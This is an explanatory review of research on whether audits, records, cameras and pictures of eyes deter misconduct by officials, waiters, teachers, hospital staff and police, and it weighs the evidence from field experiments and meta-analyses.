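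An audit could also reduce later corruption if voters remove a mayor it exposes, which economists call selection, or if more honest candidates decide to run. Mayors who want re-election may behave better because they fear exposure, and any mayor may fear prosecution. Avis and colleagues built a statistical model of mayors' choices to separate these effects and attributed 72% of the reduction to fear of legal and other non-electoral consequences. The exact share depends on the model's assumptions, but simpler comparisons also supported the legal explanation. An earlier audit raised the chance of a police operation or conviction by about 20%, though according to J-PAL this was an increase of only half a percentage point on a base of 3%. J-PAL adds that the legal effect occurred largely in municipalities with their own judicial district.

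Evidence from neighbouring towns makes it clearer that officials held back from corruption rather than losing their jobs for it, because an audit in one town doesn't remove officials in the next. When auditors visited one more neighbouring municipality, corruption fell by 7.5% in places with local radio and by 10.4% in those with local television. J-PAL reports no similar effect in places without local media.

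An 8% reduction is small, given that auditors found that about 30% of the money in a sample of reports had been diverted. It is also much smaller than the effects in the two experiments, which would make sense if a past audit changes beliefs about risk less than a letter announcing a future one does.

Audits in Puerto Rico, where municipalities can foresee when the auditors will come, had a larger effect that did not last. Bobonis, Cámara and Schwabe, whose study Zamboni and Litschig summarise, compared places audited in the period before an election with places audited shortly after one. Corruption was about 67% lower in the first group in the short run, but by later audits the two groups were equally corrupt. Mayors seem to have been less corrupt when voters were about to read the report and then become corrupt again, though there was no sign that they stole extra later to compensate. Avis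 and colleagues point out that Brazilian mayors, unlike those in Puerto Rico, could not predict their audits. That may be why the Brazilian effect lasted, but the two programmes differ in too many ways to be sure.

The effect of a crackdown in Buenos Aires faded more slowly. Di Tella and Schargrodsky found that the prices city hospitals paid for basic supplies fell by about 15% at first when the city government began to monitor them, and were still about 10% lower nine months later.

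### Moving to what nobody checks

If auditors check only some kinds of misconduct, a fall in those kinds may overstate the improvement. In Indonesia, the auditors inspected the accounts and the road but did not check who was hired. Relatives of village officials were 8 percentage points more likely to work on the project in audited villages than in other villages, and relatives of the project head were 14 points more likely. These differences are big, given that on average 30% of households had someone working on the project.

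Olken considers two explanations for why officials' relatives got more jobs. Officials who could no longer safely inflate the gravel bill may have paid their families instead, or they may have wanted a better road and trusted relatives to work hard. If trust were the reason, other well-connected villagers should also have got more jobs, and they didn't. Relatives were also more likely to get skilled work at higher wages. Olken calls this evidence suggestive, and nobody knows how much of the saved money went to relatives. Money spent on hiring relatives may still have paid for some work on the road.

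In Brazil, by contrast, audits reduced municipal employment. Lauletta, Rossi and Ruzzier (2020), in *Audits and the Quality of Government*, compared 496 municipalities audited early in the lottery programme with nearly 5,000 others. Audited municipalities later had about 12% fewer employees whom the mayor had appointed without a civil-service exam, and about 6% fewer employees overall. The effects lasted four to five years, and an index of local employment, education and health did not fall. So officials do not always respond to an audit by giving out jobs, and some of the lost jobs were probably favours. Lauletta, Rossi and Ruzzier still warn, in *Playing Whac-a-mole in the Fight Against Corruption*, that corrupt officials can switch methods and adapt over time, especially when controls cover only certain types of corruption.

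Gerardino, Litschig and Pomeranz found in *Distortion by Audit: Evidence from Public Procurement* that audits led Chilean public bodies to hold fewer competitive auctions, the purchasing method that attracted the most scrutiny. Small, local and incumbent firms then won more of the contracts, and there was some evidence that prices rose. An auction has many formal steps, and auditors carried out more than twice as many checks on one as on a comparable direct contract and found twice as many infractions. Honest officials who feared a reprimand for a paperwork error would have had the same reason to avoid auctions as corrupt ones. In the Brazilian experiment, where auditors treated an unjustified restriction on bidding as an offence in itself, officials made fewer restricted purchases.

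Misconduct could also move to a different budget, year or town. The CGU audits federal grants but not a municipality's own revenue or its general share of federal taxes, so Zamboni and Litschig had to look for indirect signs of such a move. Municipalities at higher risk of audit did not change how much they spent or what they spent it on, during the year of extra scrutiny or the year after. A mayor who was postponing corruption would probably have shifted some spending, but bribes on unaudited contracts of the usual size would not have changed these totals. *The Dark Side of the Contract*, a study of the same audit programme, suggests that if audited towns spend less, their suppliers may take their business, and perhaps their bribes, to towns where officials are still willing to deal.

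### Who pays the auditor?

Auditors can be dishonest too. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories with a high potential to pollute must hire a private firm to measure their emissions three times a year and report to the state regulator. Each factory chooses and pays its own auditor. The rules look strict on paper, since the regulator can disqualify auditors who file false reports, and no firm may audit the same factory for more than three years in a row.

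In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues checked these reports by sending independent engineers to repeat the measurements unannounced. The auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for particulates, a kind of air pollution, but the engineers found that 59% did. The auditors put 73% of plants just under the limit, at 75% to 100% of it, while the engineers found only 19% in that range. Factories paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit on average, but doing the work properly at a typical textile plant would have cost about 40,000. Some auditors probably took no measurements at all.

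Auditors probably reported false readings, because real ones would hardly have clustered so neatly below the limit. Factories knew the date of an audit in advance and could have run their filters only that day, which would have made the low readings true when taken. But that can't explain why changing the auditors' incentives made their reports more accurate.

Duflo, her colleagues and the regulator randomly assigned about half of 473 plants to a new system. They chose each plant's auditor at random, paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees from a central fund, and had engineers recheck a random 20% of the readings. In the second year, more accurate auditors also earned more. False reports of compliance fell by about 80%. The researchers also found the improvement when they compared the same audit firms working under both systems at once, so it did not depend on finding more honest auditors.

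Because the four changes were made at the same time, the experiment can't show which of them mattered most. Duflo and colleagues argue that they support one another. Without rechecks, an auditor could collect the higher fee and still take a bribe, and without random assignment, an auditor known for leniency would still attract customers. The Buenos Aires study found something similar in hospital purchasing, where higher wages reduced corruption only when the chance of an audit was reasonably high.

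The auditors in the Indonesian and Brazilian studies worked for the state, not for the people they inspected. The Indonesian auditors' findings broadly agreed with those of Olken's engineers. Villages with administrative scores one standard deviation better had 5.5 percentage points less missing spending. In Brazil, the CGU pays its auditors well and sends them in teams, so an official would have to bribe several people who have good jobs to lose.

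In Gujarat, more honest audit reports led factories to pollute less. About six months after the last audits, an independent survey found that average pollution at plants under the new system had fallen by 0.21 standard deviations relative to the other plants. The dirtiest plants made most of the reductions. They had the most to fear from an accurate report, because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties, which included cutting off a plant's electricity, for readings far above the limit.

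## What happens when people's actions at work are recorded?

Recording what people do at work has a very different effect from having someone read the record. Auditors see a sample of what people did, usually long afterwards, while a computerised till or a hospital's patient-record system logs every transaction as it happens. Researchers can therefore compare what the same person did before and after somebody began to read the log. In the restaurant and hospital studies below, recording began before the change that researchers studied.

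### Theft at the till

Waiters in American chain restaurants enter every order into a computerised till, and some use it to steal. In a trick known as the wagon wheel, a waiter takes a customer's payment for a drink, then moves that drink to the bill of a newly seated customer who has ordered the same one. The waiter reprints the first bill without the drink and pockets the difference. Other waiters cancel a sale, or mark a meal as free, after the customer has paid for it.

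Pierce, Snow and McAfee (2013), in *Cleaning House*, studied 392 restaurants in five chains that installed Restaurant Guard, a program that searches the till's records for these patterns. Each week it sends the manager a report naming the waiters involved. The vendor also ran the program on records from before installation, so the researchers could measure theft the same way before managers received any reports. They compared restaurants that had the program with others that didn't have it yet. The order of installation wasn't random, but the vendor's team chose dates to fit its travel schedule, and they had little to do with how much theft a restaurant had.

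Detected theft fell by about $24 a week per restaurant, or 22%. The sums are small because the program reports only thefts too blatant for a waiter to explain away. The weekly drop grew from $7 in the first month to $48 in the third, although not every restaurant had three months of data. Sales rose by $2,975 a week, or about 7%, and drink sales rose by 10.5%.

Pierce and colleagues think that waiters who could no longer steal safely worked harder for tips instead. Average tips did rise slightly, by 0.3% of the bill. But sales rose by more than a hundred times the fall in detected theft. Stolen payments are missing from the sales figures, so sales would also rise if waiters had been stealing far more than the program could prove and then stopped. The data can't distinguish between these two explanations. Managers may also have run the restaurant better once they spent less time looking for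 thieves.

The drop in theft came almost entirely from deterring waiters rather than removing thieves. Measured against their own earlier records, waiters stole 5 to 6 cents less per hour worked, the same drop as for the staff as a whole. Waiters with a record of theft became more likely to leave, but not in the two weeks after a report had named them, so managers probably fired few of them. In interviews, most managers said they were reluctant to fire waiters because new ones are expensive to train and the reports implicated a large part of the staff. Most managers seem to have mentioned the program to their staff instead, in an announcement or in conversation. The abstract of the published version of *Cleaning House* also attributes the improvement mainly to changed behaviour rather than staff turnover.

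At the same time, the restaurants began to receive weekly rankings of their waiters' productivity, which could account for some of the extra sales. But the rankings left out bartenders, whose sales also rose. Waiters may also have switched to carrying food and bottles home, which is harder to rule out because the program looks only for six kinds of theft at the till. Pierce and colleagues acknowledge that they could not check for this.

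### Fundraisers who did not respond

The waiters in the restaurant study probably knew that something had changed. In *Monitoring, Motivation, and Management*, Nagin, Rebitzer and colleagues (2002) varied the monitoring of call-centre fundraisers without announcing the changes. The fundraisers could cheat by reporting donations that nobody had promised. The experiment tested the "rational cheater" model, which applies Becker's account of crime to employees.

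A significant fraction of the employees cheated more when checks were rarer, as the model predicts, but a substantial proportion did not respond to the change. Some of the second group may not have noticed it, so they cannot all be counted as people with a conscience. The change was unannounced, so employees could learn of it only from how often the company challenged false reports, and one who never filed a false report would have had nothing to learn from. The experiment does establish that the average effect of monitoring hides large differences between people in the same job. If an employer stops checking, the extra misconduct will come from only some of the staff.

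### Photographs and pay

Seva Mandir, a charity in the Indian state of Rajasthan, runs one-teacher village schools, so a school closes when its teacher is absent. In August 2003, 44% of the teachers were absent when researchers visited. The charity had been scolding frequent absentees and threatening to dismiss them.

*Incentives Work* (Duflo, Hanna and Ryan, 2011) describes an experiment in which a charity gave cameras to the teachers of 57 randomly chosen schools. A pupil photographed the teacher and the class at the start and end of each day, and the camera stamped the date and time. A day counted if the two photographs were at least five hours apart and both showed at least eight children. Teachers in 56 comparison schools had no camera but knew about the programme. The researchers visited every school unannounced once a month. Over 30 months, they found 21% of the teachers with cameras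 absent, compared with 42% of the others.

The cameras came with a new pay rule. Comparison teachers earned a flat 1,000 rupees a month, while teachers with cameras earned 500 rupees for up to ten days' work and 50 more for each further day. No group had cameras and flat pay, so the experiment alone can't show whether the photographs or the money brought the teachers to school.

The pay rule helps separate the effect of pay from the effect of being recorded. Suppose a teacher has been ill and by the 21st of the month can no longer get past ten days. That teacher will earn 500 rupees whether or not the school opens again that month, but the camera still records every absence. On the first of the next month, attendance affects pay again. Duflo and colleagues found that attendance among such teachers jumped at the turn of the month, while attendance among teachers who had already passed ten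 days did not. Daily photography continued unchanged, so it can't explain the difference. The threat of dismissal could explain it only if the charity judged teachers month by month, but its head of education said it looked at a year or more.

They then built a model of how teachers decide each day whether to work. When they set the financial reward to zero, their preferred version predicted 12.9 days of work a month, the same as the comparison teachers actually worked. This implies that the cameras would have had almost no effect on attendance without the pay rule. But the result depends on the model, since the simplest version, which treated all teachers as alike, predicted only 1.3 days.

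The photographs would have had little effect if Seva Mandir had not acted on them. The charity already knew that absence was high, and it fired no teachers during the evaluation, not even those who missed almost a whole month. But it could not have paid teachers by the day without a reliable record of their daily attendance.

An obvious way for teachers to cheat was to turn up for the photographs and leave in between, but they seldom did. Researchers had both a visit and the day's photographs in 1,337 cases, and found the teacher missing at midday despite valid photographs in 54 of them. Teachers who came to school more often also didn't do less there, since visitors were as likely to find them teaching as they were to find teachers in the comparison schools teaching. About four years after the program started, attendance was still higher in the schools with cameras, at 72% against 61%, although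 the gap had roughly halved.

### Looking up other people's files

Many hospital employees can open the records of patients they are not treating. If a nurse looks up a neighbour's test results, nothing goes missing and the neighbour will probably never find out. Almost the only trace is in the system's log. *Effectiveness of Email Warning on Reducing Hospital Employees’ Unauthorized Access* (Jiang, Culbertson and Bai, 2022) reports that about a quarter of breaches of patient data come from employees who open records without authorisation.

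Their trial took place at a large academic medical centre between January and July 2018. The centre's monitoring system flagged 444 members of the medical staff who had opened the record of a patient they were not treating and had no permission to see. The centre chose 219 of them at random and emailed each of them that night to say that it had identified them as having opened a record without a known work-related purpose, and that unauthorised access was a privacy violation. The other 225 received no email. The centre disciplined nobody until the trial was over, to keep the comparison fair.

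| | Warned by email | Not warned |
|---|---|---|
| Employees flagged once | 219 | 225 |
| Employees who did it again | 4 (2%) | 90 (40%) |
| Further unauthorised accesses | 4 | 326 |
| Of these, to the same patient's record as before | 4 | 313 |

Unwarned employees were about 22 times as likely as warned employees to offend again, and they committed about 80 times as many further violations per person. The log recorded both groups equally well, and the same software scanned it. The groups differed only in whether employees learned that someone had noticed. This study comes closer than any other in this section to separating the effect of being recorded from the effect of knowing that somebody reads the recording.

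However, the email both revealed that the centre was watching and reminded staff that they needed prior written permission to open the records of relatives, friends or colleagues. Some may have thought a quick look at a cousin's file was harmless until they read the email. Nearly all the repeat visits were to the same patient's record, which suggests that people were following the progress of someone they knew more than browsing at random. Such employees may stop out of embarrassment as much as fear. To separate these motives, the centre would have needed a third group that received the rule without the accusation.

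A warned employee who still wanted to see a patient's file could also have asked a colleague to open it, which the researchers would have missed if the colleague had a reason to do so. If the employee used a colleague's login instead, the researchers would have blamed the colleague. The report's title calls the trial nonrandomised although the text describes random selection, and the methods section includes a sentence about hospitals' Medicaid costs that seems to belong to another paper. Culbertson worked for Protenus, which sells software for monitoring access to patient records. None of this seems enough to explain a difference between 2% and 40%.

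A more important limit is that everyone in the trial had already opened a file they should not have. Jiang and colleagues don't report how many employees the centre had, so we can't tell from their figures what share of the staff snoops, or how many people the log had deterred from the start. The 40% describes people who had broken the rule once and, as far as they knew, had got away with it, so we should not apply it to the typical nurse or doctor.

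Fear of the log may not explain why the other 60% of the unwarned group didn't offend again. Some may have satisfied their curiosity the first time, and those flagged in July had only a few weeks to offend again before the trial ended.

### Police body cameras

The largest trial of police body cameras found no benefit, even though officers know they are wearing a camera and the footage can end a career.

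An early experiment in Rialto, California, in 2012 suggested that police body cameras had a calming effect. Inlander's *A Big Test of Police Body Cameras Defies Expectations* describes it as the most cited study until then. Many police departments bought cameras in the following years, partly in response to shootings that bystanders had filmed.

In Washington, DC, the police department and a team of researchers randomly assigned 1,189 officers to wear cameras and 1,035 to go without. In *A randomized control trial evaluating the effects of police body-worn cameras*, Yokum, Ravishankar and Coppock followed both groups for at least seven months. Officers mostly kept to their assignment. Those with cameras uploaded about 665 videos a year each, compared with 14 for those without.

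The best estimate was that cameras led to 74 more uses of force a year per 1,000 officers, but the margin of error ran from roughly 97 fewer to 245 more. The estimate for complaints from the public was 57 more per 1,000 officers, which was also indistinguishable from no change. Arrests for disorderly conduct and the outcomes of court cases did not measurably change either.

Yokum and colleagues considered several reasons their study might have missed a real effect. Officers with and without cameras answered about a third of calls together, so the cameras may have restrained both groups. If so, use of force and complaints should have fallen across the department when the cameras arrived, and they didn't. Residents of Washington often film the police on their phones, so body cameras might add little. But the body cameras had no effect at night either, when fewer other cameras are around. The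 officers also seem to have switched their cameras on when they were supposed to.

The trial also relied on officers to report their own use of force. An officer wearing a camera may report a shove that would once have gone unreported, so more complete reporting could hide a real fall in force. But the number of complaints, which doesn't depend on what officers report, did not fall.

Reviews of many trials are only slightly more favourable to body cameras. *Body cameras may have little effect on police and citizen behaviors* (2020) reviewed 30 studies and found no clear or consistent effect on the use of force. Cameras did seem to reduce complaints, but it is unclear whether officers behaved better or people complained less about the same behaviour. *Wearing body cameras increases assaults against officers*, which reports an international set of trials, found no overall reduction in force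 and more attacks on the police.

*Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis Findings* (Jefferys, Crubaugh and colleagues, 2025) pooled 18 American studies of attempts to reduce police use of force and complaints about officers, ten of them about cameras. Where departments had tried a reform, use of force was 11% lower and complaints were 18% lower, but neither result was statistically significant, and the averages mix cameras with training and other reforms. In two of the studies, both randomised trials of cameras, the officers had volunteered. Force and complaints fell by 31% in those two, compared with 8% where participation was compulsory. The difference could easily be due to chance. If it is real, it may be because volunteers were more willing to switch their cameras on.

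Police officers can often decide when to record, unlike waiters and nurses, who can't switch off the till or the access log. In its summary of the 2020 review, the Crime and Justice Research Alliance says departments may reduce force by giving officers less discretion over when the camera runs. This would fit the other evidence in this section, but discretion can't explain the result in Washington, where officers recorded nearly everything they should have.

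Use of force is also an imprecise measure of misconduct. Police may lawfully use force, and they often have to decide in seconds, so even a camera that stopped every deliberate beating might not reduce the total much. The officers without cameras in Washington also worked among colleagues and bystanders, and anyone they mistreated could complain to an independent office. Adding cameras to this existing oversight made little difference, but the trial didn't test how those officers would behave if nobody could ever learn what they had done.

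### Why an unread recording deters little

A recording leads to a consequence only if someone looks at it and recognises what it shows. The detection probability is therefore roughly

$$p = p_{\text{recorded}} \times p_{\text{reviewed}} \times p_{\text{recognised}}$$

where each term is the chance of that step given that the earlier ones have happened. Take the employee from the first section who can gain 100 with a false expense claim. Suppose the system stores every claim, a manager checks one in a hundred, and the manager recognises half of the false ones. The detection probability is then 0.5%, and the fine would have to be 19,900 to make cheating unprofitable on average. More recording can't help, because the system already records everything. If the manager checked every claim, the probability would rise to 50% and a fine of 100 would be enough.

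The restaurants' tills already stored the evidence of theft, but no manager could search thousands of bills for a drink that had been moved from one table's bill to another. The Restaurant Guard program raised the share of records examined from close to zero to all of them. Seva Mandir also had to examine every teacher's photographs to calculate the month's pay.

Police departments have far more footage than anyone can watch. New York's police record millions of hours a year, according to a co-founder of Truleo, a company that sells software for reviewing footage, who spoke to the news organisation ProPublica. The software searches for uses of force and unprofessional language, and the police in Paterson, New Jersey, planned to use it to review all of their footage. If body cameras have failed because nobody watches the footage, misconduct should fall in departments that adopt such software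 where cameras alone had no effect. Checking whether it does would test this explanation much better than the evidence available so far, since the Washington trial did not vary how much footage supervisors watched.

Most of what we know about police footage concerns its release to the public. ProPublica found 79 killings by American police in June 2022 for which body-camera footage existed, and a year and a half later the police had released it in 33 cases. After the murder of George Floyd in 2020, New York's police promised to publish video of shootings and other critical incidents within 30 days. ProPublica counted at least 380 such incidents, and the department had met the deadline twice. In Memphis, officers noted that their cameras were on and then beat Tyre Nichols, who died. Eric Umansky, an editor at ProPublica, suggested to PBS that they went ahead because the city's police so rarely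 released footage. One case is weak evidence, but an officer who fears for his reputation has less to fear from a video that stays in the department, although a supervisor may still watch it.

The chance of review also depends on whether anyone complains. A man beaten by a police officer can demand the footage, so investigators are much more likely to watch it than footage of an ordinary hour. When a nurse reads a neighbour's file, the neighbour doesn't know about it, so nobody asks for the log. If misconduct has no obvious victim, someone has to search the records without being asked, and employees may reasonably assume that nobody does.

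People can misjudge how likely they are to be caught. The monitoring system flagged every time one of the 90 unwarned hospital employees went back to a patient's record, and the centre disciplined them all when the trial ended. Their chance of being detected had been close to 100%, but it did not stop them because they didn't know about it.

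## Do pictures of eyes make people behave better?

Some psychologists claim that people behave better when they see a picture of eyes, even though nobody is watching them. This "watching-eyes effect" would be the reverse of the hospital case, and *Reputation reminders* (2023) calls it one of the most hotly debated topics in psychology.

A picture of eyes can't report anyone or impose a penalty. Fox (2018), in *Does Technological Surveillance Change Behavior?*, argues that researchers can therefore use such pictures to separate the feeling of being watched from deterrence and from any real risk to reputation. If a picture restrained people about as well as an auditor, fear of punishment would explain much less of the behaviour described so far.

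Nettle, Harper and colleagues (2013), in *The watching eyes effect in the Dictator Game*, give the usual evolutionary explanation. People punish and avoid those who don't cooperate, but only if they find out. Natural selection may therefore have favoured people who quickly noticed when someone was looking and adjusted their behaviour without thinking. A drawing of eyes might trigger the same automatic reaction, even in someone who knows it can't see. The claim that people notice gaze quickly is well supported. According to Fox, the brain begins to form an impression of the intention behind a gaze within about 170 milliseconds. But noticing eyes quickly doesn't necessarily change what people do.

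Dear, Dutton and Fox (2019), in *Do ‘watching eyes’ influence antisocial behavior?*, question this explanation for generosity. Someone who gave money away without a real audience would lose it for nothing, so evolution should not have favoured the habit. They find it more plausible that people have a reflex to avoid being seen behaving badly, since that protects them from reprisals.

### The first experiments

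Haley and Fessler (2005) tested the idea with the dictator game, in which one player receives some money and decides how much to give to an anonymous stranger, who has no say. A selfish player who feels sure of remaining anonymous should give nothing. Some of the 124 participants saw eye-like images. According to Dear and colleagues, generosity was 31% higher with subtle eyes and 55% higher with more visible ones.

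Bateson, Nettle and Roberts (2006) tested this in a coffee room where people paid for drinks through an honesty box. Over ten weeks, they alternated between pictures of eyes and flowers on the wall. People paid 2.76 times as much in the weeks with eyes.

This is a huge effect from a small experiment. The researchers compared weeks in a single room, so anything else that changed from week to week could have affected the result. They also measured only the money in the box, which can't show whether free-riders began to pay or people who already paid gave more. Dear and colleagues left the study out of their analysis for this reason.

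Other field experiments found smaller effects. Powell, Roberts and Nettle (2012) put pictures of eyes on charity buckets in a supermarket, where most shoppers gave nothing and nobody expected them to donate. Donations were 48% higher than with control pictures.

Nettle, Nott and Bateson (2012) then put up signs with pictures of eyes to deter bicycle theft. Thefts fell from 39 to 15 at the racks with signs but rose from 31 to 51 at the racks without them. The total fell only from 70 to 66, so most of the thieves may have moved to other racks.

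The bicycle experiment is also a poor test of whether pictures of eyes affect behavior. Besides the eyes, the signs had the words "Cycle Thieves We're Watching You" and a police logo. A thief could reasonably have concluded that the police were watching those racks or had put cameras there. No rack had a sign with the words and the logo but without the eyes, so the experiment can't show that the eyes contributed anything.

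The bicycle study nevertheless influenced British public policy. Dear and colleagues report that police forces, the tax authority and anti-litter campaigns adopted pictures of eyes, and that the government's 2017 litter strategy recommended them.

### Attempts to repeat the effect

Lying for money is closer to misconduct than keeping a gift is. Cai and colleagues (2015) gave people a chance to lie for their own gain and found that a picture of eyes made no difference. In one experiment, 30 of 66 people lied with eyes present and 31 of 65 lied without them. In another, 18 of 64 lied with eyes present and 22 of 66 lied without them.

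Two teams found no effect in field experiments. Manesi and Pollet, in *No Support for the Watching Eyes Effect*, dropped 540 letters in 13 Dutch neighbourhoods to see how many people would send them on. Some envelopes had stylised eyes printed on them, while others had flowers or no picture. Over three experiments, the eyes did not significantly change how many letters came back, in rich or poor neighbourhoods. Lennon, Grant and Montrose (2017), in *Stylized and Photographic Eye Images Do Not Increase Charitable Donations*, compared six kinds of image and found no difference in donations between them.

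Rotella, Sparks and colleagues, in *No effect of ‘watching eyes’* (2021), returned to the dictator game with 355 Canadian students. They registered their hypotheses and analysis in advance, which makes it harder to pick favourable results afterwards. Each student divided $10 on a computer. One group saw stylised eyes on the screen just before deciding, and a control group saw a blank background. Students in a third group wore numbers and knew a board would show everyone's decision at the end of the session.

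The students gave away $4.06 on average, with no significant difference between the groups. Those who saw the eyes reported feeling no more watched than the control group. On a seven-point scale, they rated the statement that someone was watching how much they gave at 2.4, compared with 2.7 in the control group and 3.6 in the public group. This could explain why the eyes didn't change behaviour. However, the students answered several minutes after seeing the eyes, so a brief feeling of being watched might have worn off.

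Real publicity made no significant difference either, which is more surprising. Over half of the students in the two private groups already gave away $5, an equal split, so observation had little room to make them more generous. Also, the people who would see the board could do nothing about what they saw.

Otsubo and two co-authors (2023) ran a larger preregistered experiment online, with 1,408 Japanese adults. Participants read a short essay about either the importance of giving blood or reading habits. They then rated their willingness to give blood on a page with either eyes or a control image at the top. The essay on blood raised their willingness slightly, but the eyes had no effect. The study measured intentions rather than actual donations. The typical participant also spent only 16 seconds on the page with the image, so some may hardly have looked at it.

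When the researchers examined smaller groups afterwards, pictures of eyes did increase willingness among people who had someone else in the room and had read the essay on reading habits. This was one of several unplanned comparisons, and it went against their prediction that eyes would work better after the essay on giving blood.

*The unexpected consequence of “watching eyes”* (Dolan, 2024) describes a Chinese study that used pictures of eyes to discourage people from misreporting in an online health survey. Misreporting increased instead. This is weak evidence that eyes make people less honest, because with so many studies of a small effect, a few will probably show the opposite result by chance.

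The two most recent laboratory-style studies come from the same Chinese group. In *Imagined eye cue increased altruistic behavior toward charity instead of stranger*, Lv, Zhang and colleagues (2025) asked people to imagine for a minute that a pair of eyes was watching them, then to make 24 choices about whether to give up some of their own money for a charity. These participants agreed to 14.2 on average, compared with 10.4 among people who had imagined a flower and 9.2 among people who had tried to empty their minds. Imagining eyes had no significant effect in a dictator game with a stranger.

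The instruction was explicit, so participants could have guessed what the researchers hoped to see. Each group also had fewer than 30 people. People who imagined eyes reported feeling more watched, but this feeling did not account for their generosity. That result doesn't fit the usual explanation well.

Lv, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting the Watching-Eyes Effect in the Ultimatum Game*, used real pictures in two online studies with 260 and 256 people. In an ultimatum game, the second player can reject the first player's offer, leaving both with nothing. The researchers showed some pairs the Eye of Horus, an ancient Egyptian symbol, and others a cloud. Average offers were almost identical. In the second study, 75% of the people who saw the eye offered an equal split, compared with 89% of those who saw the cloud. This difference is the opposite of what the theory predicts, but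 it was the only significant result in 30 tests, and it was no longer significant after the researchers corrected for the number of tests.

An effect would have been hard to detect in the ultimatum game. A player who offers too little risks having the offer rejected and getting nothing, so even a selfish player has a reason to be fair. In both studies the average offer was slightly more than half, which left hardly any selfishness for a picture to reduce.

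*Watching Eyes at Home* (2026) reports a trial in which households put up pictures of eyes themselves as a reminder to recycle food waste. The weight of waste fell in the groups with eyes compared with the groups without, but the researchers could not assess whether the difference was statistically reliable. Three residents sent the materials back in protest because they saw the eyes as an attempt to monitor them, and one of them wrote out a German saying that calls the informer the greatest scoundrel in the country.

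### Combining the studies

A single small study can easily find a large effect or none by chance. Meta-analyses reduce this problem by combining many studies, but their results on watching eyes depend heavily on which studies they include. *Two meta-analyses find no evidence that “Big Brother” eyes boost generosity* (Fradera, 2016) summarises a paper by Northover and colleagues that appeared in print in 2017. Wang and colleagues published the widest-ranging analysis in 2023.

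| Meta-analysis | Studies combined | Result with eyes present |
|---|---|---|
| Nettle and colleagues | 7 dictator-game studies, 887 people | Average gift unchanged (d = 0.04); 79% gave something, compared with 73% |
| Northover and colleagues, average gift | 26 experiments on generosity, about 2,700 people | Effect size 0.03 |
| Northover and colleagues, whether people gave anything | 27 experiments on generosity, nearly 20,000 people | Effect size 0.13 |
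| Dear and colleagues | 15 experiments on antisocial behaviour | Odds of bad behaviour 35% lower |
| Wang and colleagues | 216 results from 91 articles, on many kinds of behaviour | Small improvement (g = 0.117) |

The measures *d* and *g* express a difference between two groups in standard deviations, so 0.04 means that the groups were practically the same.

Nettle and colleagues distinguished how much people gave on average from how many gave anything, which others had conflated. In their own experiment, 118 students each had £5 to divide. With posters of eyes on the walls, 80% gave something, compared with 63% when the posters showed a university logo. But the average gift was no larger, because fewer people gave away more than half. Haley and Fessler's data had also shown less variation between people when eyes were present.

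They concluded that pictures of eyes may push people toward normal behaviour, which is neither mean nor oddly generous. This would matter for misconduct, because most rules set a minimum of decent behaviour and don't reward people for exceeding it. But the evidence was thin, because the difference between 79% and 73% was barely statistically significant and the seven studies varied a lot. Two of the experiments took place in the dark, and one of the studies was done over the internet.

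Northover and colleagues had a much larger sample and did not confirm the pattern, finding no reliable effect on the average gift or on whether people gave anything. Dear and colleagues object that this analysis included two experiments done in the dark, where people should not feel watched anyway, and a third designed to show when the effect would disappear. The two experiments in the dark had only 80 participants in total, so leaving them out would hardly change an average over thousands of people.

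Wang and colleagues found a statistically significant but very small effect. If 40% of people would otherwise do the right thing, their estimate for yes-or-no behaviour implies that about 46% would do it with eyes present. They report in their abstract that the effect did not differ significantly by the kind of behaviour, the type of experiment or whether a study had been published. This gives little support to the idea that eyes work much better in some settings than in others, although real differences could have gone undetected, particularly because the overall effect is so small.

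### The claim of 35% less antisocial behaviour

Dear and colleagues got a much more favourable result by leaving out generosity. They argue that people gain little from being seen to be very generous, but reliably lose from being seen to behave badly. In experiments by Klein and Epley, people read about a man who had paid for a ticket to a charity concert. They thought he was warmer if he paid the suggested amount than if he paid less, but no warmer if he paid more than that.

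The argument is sensible, and it would explain why Northover and colleagues found nothing. The evidence for it is weaker than the headline figure suggests. In their abstract and conclusion, Dear and colleagues describe the result as a 35% reduction in the risk of antisocial behaviour, but they actually estimated a reduction in the odds. If *p* is the share of people who misbehave, the odds are

$$\frac{p}{1-p}$$

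By the paper's counts, about 40% of people who were not shown eyes misbehaved in the 12 experiments behind the main estimate, which is odds of 0.67 (40 to 60). Applying the estimated odds ratio of 0.65 gives odds of 0.43, so the risk of misbehaving falls to about 30%, a reduction of a quarter. Odds and risk are nearly the same for rare behaviour, but most of these experiments studied common behaviour.

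The experiments' results also varied far more than chance would explain. By a standard formula, about two-thirds of the variation reflects real differences between the experiments. An average over littering, lying and bribery is therefore a poor guide to any one of them. The percentages below come from the paper's counts.

| What people did | With eyes | Without eyes |
|---|---|---|
| Left litter in a café | 19% | 36% |
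| Dropped litter, two experiments with eyes on the potential litter itself | 5% and 14% | 17% and 26% |
| Dropped litter, with the same signs as at the bicycle racks | 26% | 28% |
| Destroyed some of another player's money | 18% | 39% |
| Offered a bribe in a game, first experiment | 42% | 38% |
| Offered a bribe in a game, second experiment | 37% | 77% |
| Lied for money, four experiments combined | 27% | 30% |

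The strongest evidence for the effect comes from littering, although the signs from the bicycle racks made hardly any difference to littering. The two bribery experiments came from the same paper, had only 24 to 31 people per group, and had opposite results. In another experiment, on drivers who left their engines running while they waited, pictures of eyes nearly doubled the odds of bad behaviour.

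Lying for money is the behavior in the table closest to fraud. The four experiments on it, including the two by Cai and colleagues, show a combined difference of three percentage points, which could easily be due to chance. The samples are too small to rule out a modest effect, but they don't show a reduction of a third.

The result also depends on the statistical model. A fixed-effect model assumes that every experiment measures the same underlying effect and gives the most weight to those with the most data. With 12 experiments, the estimated reduction in odds under this model was 35%. It fell to 12% when Dear and colleagues added the bicycle study, the littering experiment with the same signs, and a large campaign against dog fouling.

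A random-effects model, which allows the true effect to vary and weights the experiments more equally, gave a reduction in odds of about 35% with or without the three extra studies. This model is better when results differ so much, but it lets small experiments count for nearly as much as large ones. With all 15 experiments, the plausible reduction ranged widely, from about 10% to 53%.

Most of the drop to 12% came from the campaign against dog fouling, which supplied about half of the weight in the fixed-effect model. The charity Keep Britain Tidy put up posters with eyes at 240 sites and counted fouling there and in neighbouring areas. Fouling fell by 44% to 50% in both kinds of area. Dear and colleagues treated the neighbouring areas as controls and so counted the campaign as a slight failure. But dog owners who saw a poster may have behaved better for the whole walk, which would have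 reduced fouling in the control areas too. The fall could also have had nothing to do with the posters, and we can't tell which from this comparison.

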